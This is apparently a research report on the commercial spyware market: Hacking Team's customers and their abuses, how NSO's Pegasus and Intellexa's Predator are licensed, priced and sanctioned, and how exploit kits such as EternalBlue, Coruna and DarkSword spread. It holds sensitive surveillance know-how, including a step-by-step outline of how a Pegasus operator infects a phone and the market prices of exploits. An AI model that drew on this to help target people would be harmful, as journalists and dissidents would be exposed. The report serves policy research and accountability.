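For the three customers in the table with a maintenance fee, the fee was roughly 8% to 15% of the initial price. Customers needed maintenance because the spyware required regular updates to stay hidden from antivirus programs. Hacking Team warned in its customer policy that if it suspended support, the system would become vulnerable to detection and therefore useless. This gave the firm some power over customers after the sale, although it told the Washington Post that a suspended customer could still collect some data from devices it had already infected.

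Hacking Team seems to have depended on someone else for exploits. Citizen Lab compared seven malicious documents and found that their metadata and structure were similar enough to suggest a common maker. Six apparently installed Hacking Team's spyware, but one installed an unrelated program, so the maker was probably a separate firm that served customers of more than one product. One used a zero-day in Adobe Flash in late 2013. Citizen Lab suspected the French exploit seller Vupen, which issued what the researchers called oblique denials. ProPublica reports that the FinFisher files also list Vupen as a supplier. If Citizen Lab was right, the two competitors and their dozens of government customers relied partly on the same small company for exploits.

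Customers also needed help choosing how to reach their targets. Human Rights Watch found that Hacking Team repeatedly asked Ethiopian officials about the people they intended to infect, so it could help them write more convincing messages. This is hard to reconcile with the firm's statement that it had no access to information about who its customers were targeting.

Some customers needed much more basic training. In January 2014, after Sudan's intelligence service had paid for the system, a Hacking Team engineer reported from a training session that nobody there was ready to use it. He wrote that 90% of the trainees had trouble typing a username and serious difficulty moving the mouse. Citizen Lab had seen a Sudanese endpoint as early as December 2012, more than a year before that session. Someone in Sudan may have been able to use the system, but an online server is little evidence of its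 operators' skill.

### When poorer states bought

Some poorer states bought the product in the same year as richer ones, or earlier. Ethiopia and Sudan first bought it in 2012, as did South Korea. Uzbekistan first bought it in 2011, the same year as the FBI, and Morocco in 2009. Some rich customers came later, including the Zürich police in 2014 and the Danish police in 2015.

Hacking Team's first recorded customer was an Italian police unit in 2004, and Spain's intelligence service followed in 2006. But 21 of the 41 countries on the client list first bought between 2011 and 2013, including both the US and Ethiopia. For most governments, the timing seems to have depended more on when Hacking Team expanded its sales than on national wealth.

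The dates in the client list can be wrong by a year or so. Human Rights Watch found that Hacking Team had sold to Ethiopia as early as 2011, and The Intercept dates Morocco's purchases to at least 2010, a year later than the list does. The files also don't show how long the leading intelligence services had similar tools before anyone could buy them.

Ethiopia also began using its purchase quickly. On 5 November 2012, probably less than two years after the original sale, Hacking Team congratulated its Ethiopian customer on infecting a first target.

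### Customers who misused or mishandled the system

In December 2013, someone tried three times to infect the computers of two employees of Ethiopian Satellite Television, an independent station run largely by Ethiopians living abroad. In February 2014, Citizen Lab linked the attempts to the Ethiopian government and to Hacking Team's spyware. In November and December 2014, the same attacker targeted the station's journalists again, using what Citizen Lab (2015) identified as two updated versions of the spyware.

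Hacking Team says it suspended support for Ethiopia in the autumn of 2014. It says the inquiry into the alleged abuse was inconclusive, and that some in the company wanted to suspend Ethiopia simply because its investigators were inept. After Citizen Lab exposed the later attacks in March 2015, staff complained that the Ethiopians had reused an email address from an earlier attack, which helped the researchers find them. The operations chief favoured closing the account but noted that "700k is a relevant sum". The firm suspended Ethiopia again, asked it for an explanation, and reinstated its licence within weeks.

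By April 2015, Hacking Team was negotiating a new Ethiopian contract worth at least $700,000. Because the customer was incompetent, the deal included months of training and a permanent presence on site. The company later told Human Rights Watch that it had ended all relations with Ethiopia earlier that year, but the emails show that the talks were still unfinished when the company was breached in July.

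Other customers also kept their access after allegations of misuse. Hacking Team's executives asked the Turkish police about an apparent attack on an American citizen. The police denied any involvement and were still customers in 2015. Sudan lost its service in November 2014, but an executive linked the cutoff, in an email, to Italian export talks. A UN sanctions panel had also been asking about the sale since June.

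The South Korean case is less clear. Citizen Lab found circumstantial evidence of interest in Korean speakers who used local apps or Korean editions of Samsung phones, but it could not identify individual targets or prove misuse from the leaked data. The intelligence service's director told lawmakers that a limit of 20 devices was too low for spying on civilians and that his agency had used the programs mainly for research. His argument about the limit is weak because the limit applied only to devices monitored at the same time.

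### What became of the two firms

In the autumn of 2014, before Hacking Team was itself hacked, the Italian government nearly put it out of business by freezing its exports over human rights concerns. The chief executive wrote that the company had about €2 million and was spending about €500,000 a month, so its money would have lasted about four months. The firm asked its Italian customers for help, who included the military police and the prime minister's office. The government lifted the freeze in November and the following April granted the firm a general licence to export to members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls.

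The breach that July exposed Hacking Team's customers, its source code and a Flash zero-day, which Adobe fixed three days after the leak. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general licence in 2016. FinFisher lasted much longer after its own breach, operating for more than seven years until German authorities raided it and it became insolvent.

Governments that wanted spyware found other suppliers. When Bahrain's use of FinFisher against activists became public in 2012, a Hacking Team account manager wrote to colleagues that "there's an opportunity in Bahrain". The country's defence ministry bought Hacking Team's system the next year. Ethiopia, which had also used FinFisher, turned to a third vendor, the Israeli firm Cyberbit. *Chasing Shadows*, a book by Citizen Lab's director Ron Deibert, cites a December 2017 report on attacks against Ethiopian dissidents with Cyberbit's spyware. Ethiopia therefore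 found a replacement within two and a half years of the Hacking Team breach, and possibly much sooner, since the new spyware must have been in use before the report.

In January 2026, Korzak listed both Hacking Team and FinFisher as out of business, though for Hacking Team this is true only of the original company. InTheCyber, an Italian security firm, acquired it in 2019 and turned it into Memento Labs. Memento Labs still had government customers in October 2025, when TechCrunch reported that its chief executive had confirmed that one of them had been caught using its malware.

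## Pegasus and Predator: what a licence allows, what it costs and what sanctions changed

After the Hacking Team breach, NSO Group's Pegasus and Intellexa's Predator became the best-known spyware products. Both vendors limit how many phones a customer can infect at once and in which countries. Much of what outsiders know about these licence terms comes from a lawsuit that WhatsApp and its parent company Meta filed against NSO in California in October 2019, and from an Intellexa offer that leaked on a cybercrime forum in August 2022.

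### From a phone number to an infected phone

Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) draws on NSO training slides and product descriptions that came out in the lawsuit to reconstruct how a customer uses Pegasus. The most detailed description dates from August 2018, so some steps may have changed since.

1. The operator opens a case, which groups targets around one investigation or organisation, and enters a target's phone number. The system often needs nothing else.
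2. The system checks whether the number belongs to a smartphone, whether the phone runs Android or iOS, which apps it has, and whether it is switched on. It also looks up which network and country the phone is in, without alerting the owner.
3. The system compares the number's country code and the phone's current location with the customer's licence.
4. The system picks a method. It prefers a zero-click attack, which NSO calls "covert". If it has none for that phone, it suggests a one-click ("triggered") attack and helps the operator write the message that carries the link.
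5. The operator approves the attempt. The system then sends the exploit, installs the implant and reports whether it worked.
6. The implant sends data back to servers in the customer's building. The operator can also send it commands, for example to switch on the microphone.

The operator never needs to know which exploit the system is using, because the screen shows only a broad label such as "iOS Covert".

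The licence limits how many different people the customer may target, how many phones it may keep infected at once, and which countries it may reach. A low cap on the number of different people would rule out the rapid switching from phone to phone that Scott-Railton described, but it is unclear how high NSO usually sets the cap.

Pegasus collects saved passwords and login tokens, so a customer can keep reading someone's cloud accounts after the phone is clean and the slot has gone to another target. A customer with 15 slots may therefore be watching many more than 15 people. But one person of interest can also take up several slots. Some targets have no smartphone or are very careful with it, and in those cases NSO's training slides suggest infecting the phones of people close to them, such as relatives or colleagues.

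Most NSO customers can't infect American or Israeli phones. Amnesty International points out that this is a policy rather than a technical limit, since NSO has indicated that customers based in those countries could get access to local numbers. A customer can license more countries later if NSO and, most likely, the export authority agree.

Other restrictions protect the secrecy of the system. They limit how often an operator can try to infect the same person's phone and set a minimum wait between attempts, because even a failed attempt can leave traces on the phone. NSO calls the system that manages these limits "Abuse Prevention".

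NSO had no zero-click attacks in 2013, but forensic evidence indicates that it had them for iPhones by 2017 and for most Android phones by early 2018. A government can also infect a phone without a click by redirecting its web traffic to a malicious page while the owner is browsing. This requires help from the target's mobile operator, which a government can probably get much more easily at home than abroad.

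### Who runs the system

NSO and WhatsApp disagreed about who operates Pegasus. In The Record's *1,400 Pegasus spyware infections detailed in WhatsApp’s lawsuit filings*, an NSO spokesperson said that "the system is operated solely by our clients". WhatsApp's lawyers argued that a customer places an order for a phone's data and NSO controls everything else.

The internal documents support part of each account. The customer keeps the dashboard and storage servers on its own premises, chooses the targets and reads the data. NSO writes the exploits and runs the servers that deliver them and relay the stolen data. An NSO department called White Services rents those servers and registers email addresses, WhatsApp accounts and web domains in ways that hide who is behind them. An NSO centre monitors customers' systems around the clock for faults and signs of exposure. The Record reports that, according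 to WhatsApp's filings, NSO's chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified that the company and its software handled installation and that customers had no part in it.

NSO says in its product description that support staff see security alerts but can't see data about targets. WhatsApp's lawyers had no practical way to check this in the software, because NSO would let only Israeli citizens in Israel view the code it produced.

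The lawsuit did not settle who operates Pegasus. In *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2024), Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found NSO liable under federal and Californian computer-crime laws and for breaching WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO argued that its clients, not the company, had obtained the information. Hamilton replied that the federal law also covers conspiracy, so NSO would be liable even if its clients had obtained it.

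How NSO and its customers divide the work matters more to the spread of hacking tools than the legal label for the arrangement. Amnesty International concludes that Pegasus can't work without NSO's continuing involvement. A government with a Pegasus licence can spy on phones for as long as NSO serves it, but it never holds an exploit that it could study, copy or keep using after the contract ends. In that respect it gains less than a state that buys exploits outright, let alone one that finds its own.

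The same arrangement helps outsiders count customers. NSO sets up separate accounts and domains for each customer, and across hundreds of cases Amnesty has never found two customers sharing any. If the same account was used to attack two phones, the same customer very probably chose both. But counting groups of targets would give too many customers, because some groups don't belong to a customer. In the leaked list of phone numbers behind the Pegasus Project, a 2021 press investigation, Amnesty matched two groups to systems that NSO's salespeople used for demonstrations, and another seems to come from internal testing.

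### What happens when a patch breaks an exploit

The court records give dates for several replacements. NSO's first zero-click attack on most Android phones, called Heaven, worked through WhatsApp and reached customers in the first half of 2018. WhatsApp changed its systems that September and December, and in December an NSO employee complained that every installation was failing. By February 2019 NSO had a successor, Eden, which got round the changes. WhatsApp discovered and blocked Eden in May 2019, after attacks on about 1,400 devices. NSO then supplied Erised, and continued to supply it after WhatsApp sued, until further changes blocked Erised some time after May 2020.

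Attacks through WhatsApp were NSO's only zero-click method for Android in those years, so its customers seem to have gone without one for about two months in the winter of 2018–2019. The replacement, Erised, apparently worked only on Samsung phones. Customers could still send links to other Android phones, but a careful target might not tap on them.

NSO had several zero-click attacks on iPhones in the same period. One, Dragonfly, worked through iMessage. Customers used it heavily in 2019, until changes Apple made in response to research by Google's Project Zero broke it, probably by accident. Forensic investigators found three more in use in 2020 and 2021.

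The Heaven exploit worked for less than a year, Eden for about three months and Erised for perhaps a year. If a customer had somehow kept a copy of one after losing its licence, it would have had a working zero-click attack on Android for between a few months and about a year. That makes Intellexa's promise of replacement exploits for a year so valuable to a buyer who can't write any.

### What a licence costs

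Sarit Bizinsky Gil, NSO's vice-president of global business operations, described Pegasus prices when she testified for the company in September 2024. In the excerpts published as Meta's *Designation List Report* (2025), she recalled that the standard price in Europe from 2018 to 2020 was around $7 million for 15 simultaneous targets, using one-click attacks only. Zero-click attacks could add $1 million to $1.5 million, mainly for older customers whose original contracts did not include them. Permission to use Pegasus outside the customer's own country could add $1 million to $2 million. These figures are approximate, as she said several times that she didn't remember exactly.

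Intellexa's offer had a similar structure. The basic price of €8 million covered one-click attacks on ten phones at a time, and the phones had to be in the customer's own country and use SIM cards from that country. According to Google, the customer could add SIM cards from five more countries for €1.2 million. For another €3 million, the implant would survive a restart of the phone, a feature known as persistence.

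The table divides each price by the number of phones the customer may have infected at once.

| Offer | Price | Phones at once | Price per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSO, Europe, one-click | $7 million | 15 | $467,000 |
| NSO with zero-click | $8–8.5 million | 15 | $533,000–567,000 |
| NSO with zero-click and use abroad | $9–10.5 million | 15 | $600,000–700,000 |
| Intellexa, one-click, home country | €8 million | 10 | €800,000 |
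| Intellexa with five more countries | €9.2 million | 10 | €920,000 |
| Intellexa with five more countries and persistence | €12.2 million | 10 | €1.22 million |

Intellexa asked for clearly more per phone than NSO had a few years earlier. Its price may have been higher partly because the package included a system for analysing the data, and partly because it was an opening offer that a buyer could have negotiated down. Both prices are far above the €22,400 per permitted target that South Korea paid Hacking Team in 2012.

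Persistence, which keeps an implant on the phone after a restart, looks expensive. Google says many customers do without it, partly because a persistent implant is easier to detect. They reinfect the phone after each restart instead. The basic Intellexa licence allows 100 infections, or ten for each of the ten slots, which is one per slot about every five weeks over the guaranteed year. A target who restarted their phone once a week would use up a slot's share in ten weeks, so a customer whose targets restarted often could run out of infections long before the year ended.

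The price of a licence can be compared with what brokers offer researchers for exploits. In April 2024 the broker Crowdfense was advertising up to $3 million for an exploit against Chrome and up to $3.5 million for one against Safari, the usual browsers on Android phones and iPhones. It offered $5 million to $7 million for a zero-click attack on an iPhone. A government that wanted one-click access to both kinds of phone, as in the Intellexa offer, would need something like the Chrome and Safari exploits, at a cost of up to $6.5 million. That is most of the price of a licence, and the government would still lack an implant, servers, training and replacement exploits after the next patch.

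The comparison is rough because these were the highest prices a broker would pay, a government buying from the broker would pay more, and the offers are about two years newer than Intellexa's. The buyer of an exploit can also use it on as many phones as it likes, so the price per phone could be much lower than under a licence. However, every attack increases the risk that someone notices and the maker fixes the flaw.

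Vendors can sell the whole package for little more than the price of the exploits because they sell the same exploits to many customers. Google found that Intellexa had sold attacks based on five zero-days from 2021 to at least eight governments. If each paid €8 million, to take an illustrative price, eight governments would have paid €64 million in total. Calcalist's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack* puts NSO's profit from one WhatsApp flaw at $40 million, from 1,223 targets. That is about $33,000 per target, much less than the price of a slot, because one slot can be used for several targets in turn.

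### Who controls the sales

NSO needs an Israeli export licence for each sale, so the Israeli government has a say in who gets Pegasus. In November 2021, a few months after the Pegasus Project, Israeli newspapers reported that the defence ministry had cut its list of approved destinations for cyber exports from 102 countries to 37. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco and Mexico were reportedly among those removed.

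A cut of that size must have affected some existing customers. Feldstein and Kot list 44 governments that had bought spyware from firms based in Israel or connected to it. Even if all 37 countries still approved were among those 44, seven known customers would have been left out, and the true number is probably higher because some approved countries had surely never bought any. Not all of the 44 depended on an Israeli licence, though, because some had bought from Israeli-owned firms based elsewhere, such as Cytrox in North Macedonia. It is also unclear whether the ministry ended existing contracts or only refused new ones.

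The United States began with its Entity List, which names foreign companies that American firms need a special licence to supply with controlled goods and technology. As DFRLab recounts, the Commerce Department added NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, in November 2021, making them the first spyware vendors on the list. Four companies connected with Intellexa and Cytrox followed in July 2023. Officials review applications to supply NSO and Candiru under a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021), meaning they will normally refuse. The listing makes it harder for a vendor to get American technology, but it doesn't stop foreign governments from buying Pegasus or Americans from buying the vendor itself.

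In March 2023 an executive order barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens national security or has enabled human rights abuses, but it allowed other products. *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that the immigration agency ICE signed a $2 million contract in 2024 with Paragon, an Israeli vendor that presented itself as the ethical choice. ICE reactivated the contract in 2025.

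In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, one of his associates and five companies, freezing any American assets they had and barring Americans from dealing with them. It sanctioned five more people and another company in September 2024, and lifted the sanctions on three people in December 2025. These sanctions go further than the Entity List because they cover money as well as technology, and so block American investment.

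Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to get governments to agree on common rules. It produced a code of practice for states in April 2025, which 21 governments initially supported, though Israel did not. Under the code, states should control exports, use these tools lawfully and under supervision, and hold vendors to account, but it is voluntary and has no penalties. The code was only a year old when Britain's count of about 100 adopters of these tools became public, so it explains little about that number.

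None of these measures deals properly with middlemen. The Atlantic Council identified ten resellers and brokers in Mexico alone, and Mexican government documents show that NSO sold Pegasus to state buyers through such firms. Some of their contracts apparently disguised the product and its maker. Five months after the Pall Mall code, the Atlantic Council found that brokers and resellers were still absent from American policy and international talks.

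Lawsuits against NSO have had mixed results. Judges had already dismissed cases by Jamal Khashoggi's widow and by journalists from the Salvadoran newspaper El Faro, mostly because the events or the people had too little connection to the court. WhatsApp's case had a closer connection, because WhatsApp is an American company and the court found that Pegasus code had passed through its Californian servers 43 times in May 2019. *When Courts Reach the Merits, Spyware Loses* (Villegas Bravo, 2025) reports that the jury awarded $444,719 plus $167.25 million in punitive damages. *Pegasus creator NSO Group reboots under new ownership, eyes US market* (Jacobs) reports that the total later fell to $4 million. That is less than the price of one standard European licence and a tenth of what NSO reportedly earned from the WhatsApp flaw. The court also prohibited NSO from targeting WhatsApp, which may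 cost the company more than the damages because it would have to find other ways into phones. NSO planned to appeal.

### Did the sanctions hurt the vendors?

NSO's finances got worse. Weeks after the American listing, the rating agency Moody's downgraded the company and warned that it might default on roughly $500 million of debt. At the damages trial, NSO reported losses of $9 million for 2023 and $12 million for 2024. It had a reason to look poor because it faced punitive damages, but giving false figures in court would have been risky.

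Revenue from two more European licences a year would have covered either loss. The debt dates from before the listing, so sanctions can explain at most why NSO struggled to service it.

A group led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds has since bought NSO for an undisclosed price, and David Friedman, a former American ambassador to Israel, became its chairman in November 2025. In January 2021 the press reported that NSO was considering a stock-market listing at a $2 billion valuation. If the new owners paid a small fraction of that, it would be good evidence of damage, but $2 billion was only the valuation NSO hoped for, and the lawsuits and debt would explain part of any fall.

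NSO's spending on lobbying is stronger evidence that the listing did harm. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, counts at least $7.6 million in fees between 2020 and 2024, and the campaign to overturn the listing was continuing in March 2026. Candiru also hired a law firm and a lobbying firm to get off the list. Companies wouldn't pay for this if the listing did them no harm. However, some of the spending came before the listing, and the harm may be largely lost opportunities in the United States. Friedman has said he wants American law enforcement agencies as customers, and NSO could badly want that market even if its sales elsewhere had fully recovered.

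Predator's operators also seem to have been affected. The security firm Recorded Future saw activity on Predator's servers fall after researchers exposed them and the Treasury imposed its sanctions in 2024. The exposure may have mattered more than the sanctions, since customers had to abandon servers that had been identified. Later that year, the firm found new servers in use.

### Did buyers and vendors find a way round them?

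Both products kept working after the American listings. In September 2023, two months after Intellexa's companies went on the Entity List, Google and Citizen Lab found Predator aimed at an Egyptian opposition politician who had announced he would run for president. That same month, nearly two years after NSO's listing, Citizen Lab found a new zero-click attack that delivered Pegasus to an iPhone. In December 2023 Google discovered another NSO customer using a zero-day in Chrome. The listing may have affected NSO's supplies, but it did not stop the company from finding new exploits or serving its customers.

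There is less evidence that customers went to rivals because of the sanctions. The most direct statement is from NSO's chief executive, Shohat, who said in an August 2024 deposition, reported by Courthouse News, that he believed several competitors had developed similar capabilities since October 2019. He probably knows the market as well as anyone, but it suited NSO to suggest that punishing one company would achieve little, and the existence of competitors doesn't show that any government switched to them. Ethiopia's changes of vendor show that a determined customer can replace its supplier, but they followed leaks and bad publicity, and the United States had not sanctioned the firms Ethiopia left.

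Claims that sanctions drove vendors to new countries need similar care, because vendors were already moving before anyone sanctioned them. Intellexa moved from Cyprus to Greece, but it already had a Greek company before the United States listed it. DFRLab found that vendors regularly changed their names and jurisdictions in the years up to 2023, and the Atlantic Council found the pattern roughly unchanged in 2024. If sanctions had caused a wave of moves, the pattern should have become stronger. Moving does make sanctions easier to evade, because a listing applies to named companies and a new company is cheap to set up.

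Candiru is a clearer case of a vendor getting around sanctions. It renamed itself Saito Tech, and in April 2025 the American firm Integrity Partners bought it for $30 million in a deal that Panagiotopoulos describes as meant to "bypass US sanctions". The price is about that of four European Pegasus licences, which suggests that Candiru survived but was not thriving.

The number of American investors has grown too. The Atlantic Council listed 12 in its first edition and 31 in the second, after dropping one and adding 20, all from 2024. One of the new investors is AE Industrial Partners, a private equity firm that bought into Paragon late that year. The Atlantic Council sees the increase as a contradiction of American policy. That is plainly true for Candiru, but Paragon was never on the Entity List, so investment in it could equally mean that investors are avoiding sanctioned vendors and backing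 acceptable ones, which is roughly what the policy was supposed to encourage. The totals also count investors rather than dollars, so several funds that join one deal add several names to the list.

Paragon's record since then is a reason not to rely too much on that distinction. In early 2025 it emerged that its spyware had been used against journalists and activists in Italy, and the company cut ties with its Italian customers. Steering buyers towards an approved vendor does little good if a government then abuses that vendor's product.

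The total number of states that have bought spyware has kept rising, which fits the view that buyers find someone to sell to them. Sanctions have not closed the market to newcomers, since two to eight states still buy for the first time each year. But the total includes lapsed customers, so it can't show whether sanctions made any of NSO's customers give up spyware. Sanctions and export limits probably have their largest effect on renewals and on the quality of what customers can get, and the total measures neither.

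The sanctions seem to have made business more expensive for the firms they named, and NSO spent heavily to escape them. They appear to have had little effect on whether a government with €8 million can buy working phone spyware. Some governments may well have lost Pegasus after Israel shortened its export list and had to settle for something worse, which would have helped the people they wanted to spy on. This effect is the hardest to see, because a customer who fails to find a good replacement leaves no trace for investigators.

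### What a fair comparison would need

All of this evidence compares the same firms or the same market before and after sanctions, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other events at the time. Between July and November 2021, the Pegasus Project published its findings, the United States listed NSO, Israel reportedly shortened its export list and Apple sued NSO. Any of these could have driven away a customer or a lender. Apple and Google were also making phones harder to break into, which would have raised NSO's costs with or without sanctions.

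Comparing a sanctioned vendor with a similar one that escaped sanctions would help show what the sanctions changed. Candiru and Paragon are the closest pair, since both are Israeli and found American buyers within about half a year of each other. Paragon got a federal contract while Candiru was paying lobbyists to get off the Entity List. But American officials listed Candiru because of how its customers had behaved, and Paragon had hired Washington consultants from the start to stay on good terms with the government. The two firms would probably have fared differently even without the Entity List.

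Israel's export list offers a better comparison in principle. If press reports are right, 65 countries lost their approval at about the same time and 37 kept it. With the dates of purchases and renewals in both groups, a researcher could check whether the 65 bought less spyware from 2022 onwards or bought it from firms outside Israel instead. The ministry presumably kept the countries it trusted most, so the groups already differed, and the researcher would have to compare how each changed over time. The Israeli government knows which licences it issued, but purchases from other countries' vendors are scattered across the records of brokers and of governments that have good reason to keep them secret.

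## Exploits that escaped their owners: EternalBlue, Coruna and DarkSword

Pegasus customers never hold the exploits they use. But an exploit is code, and anyone who gets a copy through theft, a leak or capture can use it without the owner's permission. Two governments other than its owner used EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that leaked in 2017, in attacks within 74 days of its publication. Coruna and DarkSword, two sets of iPhone exploits that came to light in March 2026, passed between spies, surveillance vendors' customers and, in Coruna's case, criminals, though how they changed hands is much less clear.

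### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. The agency has never publicly confirmed this, but former officials told the Washington Post in May 2017 that the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years.

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, reportedly after the NSA warned the company that the exploit was no longer secret. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which had been releasing the agency's tools since the previous summer, posted EternalBlue online for anyone to download. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools.

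Four weeks later, on 12 May, the WannaCry attack began. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. It used EternalBlue to copy itself between unpatched computers without anyone clicking on anything. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It started with a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program and spread to large international companies. It looked like ransomware but destroyed their data. Both governments blamed the Russian military.

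Microsoft had released the fix 59 days before WannaCry began and 105 days before NotPetya did, so neither attack could use EternalBlue against an updated machine. Many organisations had not installed the update, and for some old versions of Windows, such as XP, Microsoft made the fix generally available only after WannaCry had started. NotPetya could also spread to patched machines on the same network by using passwords it stole from infected computers, so not all of its damage can be attributed to the leak.

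North Korea and Russia already had capable hacking units before the leak, and Scott-Railton counts Russia among his Tier A states. The leak saved them the work of finding a flaw and writing a reliable exploit for it.

### Coruna

Coruna contains 23 exploits that combine into five complete chains. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), the kit works against iPhones running versions of iOS released from September 2019 to December 2023. When an iPhone opens a prepared web page, the kit identifies the model and software version and picks the matching exploits. It stops if the owner has switched on Lockdown Mode, Apple's setting for people at high risk of attack.

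Google first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance vendor used it in a narrowly targeted attack. Google doesn't name the vendor or the customer. The attack began with an exploit for a flaw that Apple had fixed on 22 January 2024, so even this customer was attacking a phone that hadn't been updated for a year.

In the summer of 2025, the same code appeared on many hacked Ukrainian websites, from online shops to suppliers of industrial equipment. A suspected Russian espionage group, which Google tracks as UNC6353, used it against selected iPhone users in one area. At the end of the year, a profit-seeking group in China put the whole kit on a very large number of fake websites, mostly about finance. These sites attacked iPhones in any country.

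The Chinese group's implant searched for bank details and the word sequences that unlock cryptocurrency wallets, rather than conversations. It had modules for 18 apps, nearly all of them wallets. The log messages are in Chinese, and Google thinks an AI model may have written some of the comments. In one place the group mistakenly used a debug version of the kit, which showed researchers the exploits' internal names. Google had recovered only parts of Coruna from its two earlier users, who chose their victims carefully. It recovered the whole kit once criminals were using it indiscriminately.

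Google may not have noticed these users in the order they got the kit. The suspected Russian group could have had its copy before February 2025. If the unnamed vendor was the original developer, the February attack was ordinary use by a legitimate customer, and the kit may have escaped only afterwards. If the vendor was another company, Coruna had already left its first owner by then.

#### Who made it

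Google doesn't identify Coruna's developer, but says the code contains extensive notes in native English. The security firm iVerify, which had been tracking Coruna separately, points to the United States, with varying confidence. A summary line in its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) says as fact that the United States built the kit and that someone later leaked or stole it and resold it, while the text below says "very likely the United States". iVerify's co-founder Rocky Cole called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet" in a webinar covered in Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026), and the firm spoke to CyberScoop of "some evidence". The more cautious versions fit the published evidence better, since it is mostly the English notes and a resemblance to other code attributed to the US government.

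Two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris provide more direct evidence. They told TechCrunch that the company's hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of Coruna, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. Both knew the division's iPhone tools, but they are anonymous. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) summarises TechCrunch's article as showing that Coruna is "definitely of US origin", which is more than the two sources said.

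The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) compared Coruna's code with that of Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign it had uncovered in 2023. It concludes that Coruna is an updated version of a framework that Triangulation used at least in part. It is also confident that the same author wrote both sets of exploits for the iPhone's kernel, the core of the operating system. Of Coruna's five kernel exploits, one is an updated version of a Triangulation exploit, and two others date from after Kaspersky made the campaign public.

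This gives a rough earliest date for the kit's escape, since whoever passed it on must have had access to the developer's work in 2023 or later. Ordinary criminals were using a related kit about two to three years after Triangulation was discovered, though Triangulation had begun earlier.

The evidence makes it likely that a contractor working for the US and its allies wrote at least some of Coruna. It doesn't show that an American agency ever used the kit. The native English doesn't show that the developers were American either, because L3Harris had formed Trenchant from two Australian companies.

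Google says it is "unclear" how the kit changed hands, but that the pattern suggests an active market in second-hand zero-day exploits. Cole also believes the kit passed through brokers. Neither has published a record of a sale.

### DarkSword

DarkSword is a single exploit chain for iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. It was newer than Coruna when it spread, and more users had it within a short time. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), published in coordination with the security firms iVerify and Lookout, describes four campaigns.

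The first DarkSword campaign that Google saw, in early November 2025, used a site that imitated Snapchat to attack people in Saudi Arabia. Google has not linked the group behind it, UNC6748, to any government. Later that month a customer of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor, used DarkSword in Turkey, and in January 2026 another customer used it in Malaysia. By December 2025 UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, was also using DarkSword to attack visitors to Ukrainian websites, and it continued into March 2026.

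The table gives dates for all three tools. For the iPhone kits, these are the dates when investigators saw an attack, which can be much later than when the attacker got the tool.

| Tool | Event | Date | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | Microsoft releases a fix | 14 March 2017 | – |
| EternalBlue | Shadow Brokers publish the exploit | 14 April 2017 | 31 days |
| EternalBlue | WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 28 days |
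| EternalBlue | NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 46 days |
| Coruna | Apple fixes the newest entry flaw | 22 January 2024 | – |
| Coruna | Surveillance vendor's customer | February 2025 | about 13 months |
| Coruna | Suspected Russian spies, Ukraine | summer 2025 | 4–6 months |
| Coruna | Criminals in China | end of 2025 | 4–6 months |
| DarkSword | UNC6748, Saudi Arabia | early November 2025 | – |
| DarkSword | PARS Defense, Turkey | late November 2025 | 2–4 weeks |
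| DarkSword | Suspected Russian spies, Ukraine | December 2025 or earlier | at most about 5 weeks |
| DarkSword | PARS Defense customer, Malaysia | January 2026 | at most about 2 months |

Google doesn't say who developed DarkSword or how its users obtained it. It may never have escaped, since the developers could have sold it to several customers. All three users adapted the same basic code, which Google attributes to the developers, to their own needs. UNC6748 began with one entry exploit, added a second a few days later and had one for iOS 18.7 by the end of the month. Someone with a single stolen copy would not normally receive updates, but the group could have had most of the pieces from the start. Google suspects that the second exploit was written months before the group used it, because it did not support iOS 18.7, which was already two months old.

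UNC6353 seems more likely to have had a second-hand copy. Its version didn't support iOS 18.7, although the other two users' versions did in November, and a comment in Russian suggests that its programmers didn't know whether one part of the code was necessary. It also used a data-collecting program that Google thinks the DarkSword developers wrote, and which still contained debugging messages. However, its copy matched exploits to iOS versions correctly, unlike UNC6748's, so the group either fixed this bug itself or got a later version from the developers.

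The suspected Russian group's move from Coruna to DarkSword suggests how quickly a group can replace an exploit kit. In the summer of 2025 it was using Coruna, which fails on any iPhone updated after January 2024. By December it had exploits for phones that were only months behind on updates. The group may have had both kits all along, but if it went looking for a replacement when Coruna became less useful or when investigators cleaned up the Ukrainian sites, it found one in about half a year or less.

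### Brokers and resellers

The Atlantic Council distinguishes two kinds of middlemen in its 2026 study, which relies heavily on anonymous interviews with people in the trade. A broker buys flaws or exploits from researchers and sells them on, usually one component at a time. A reseller acquires the rights to a finished product and often rebrands it or adds training and support. The Italian firm RCS Lab, for instance, helped sell Hacking Team's system to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan.

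NSO can still cut off a customer who bought Pegasus through a reseller, but a broker hands over the code itself, which the buyer can then copy or resell.

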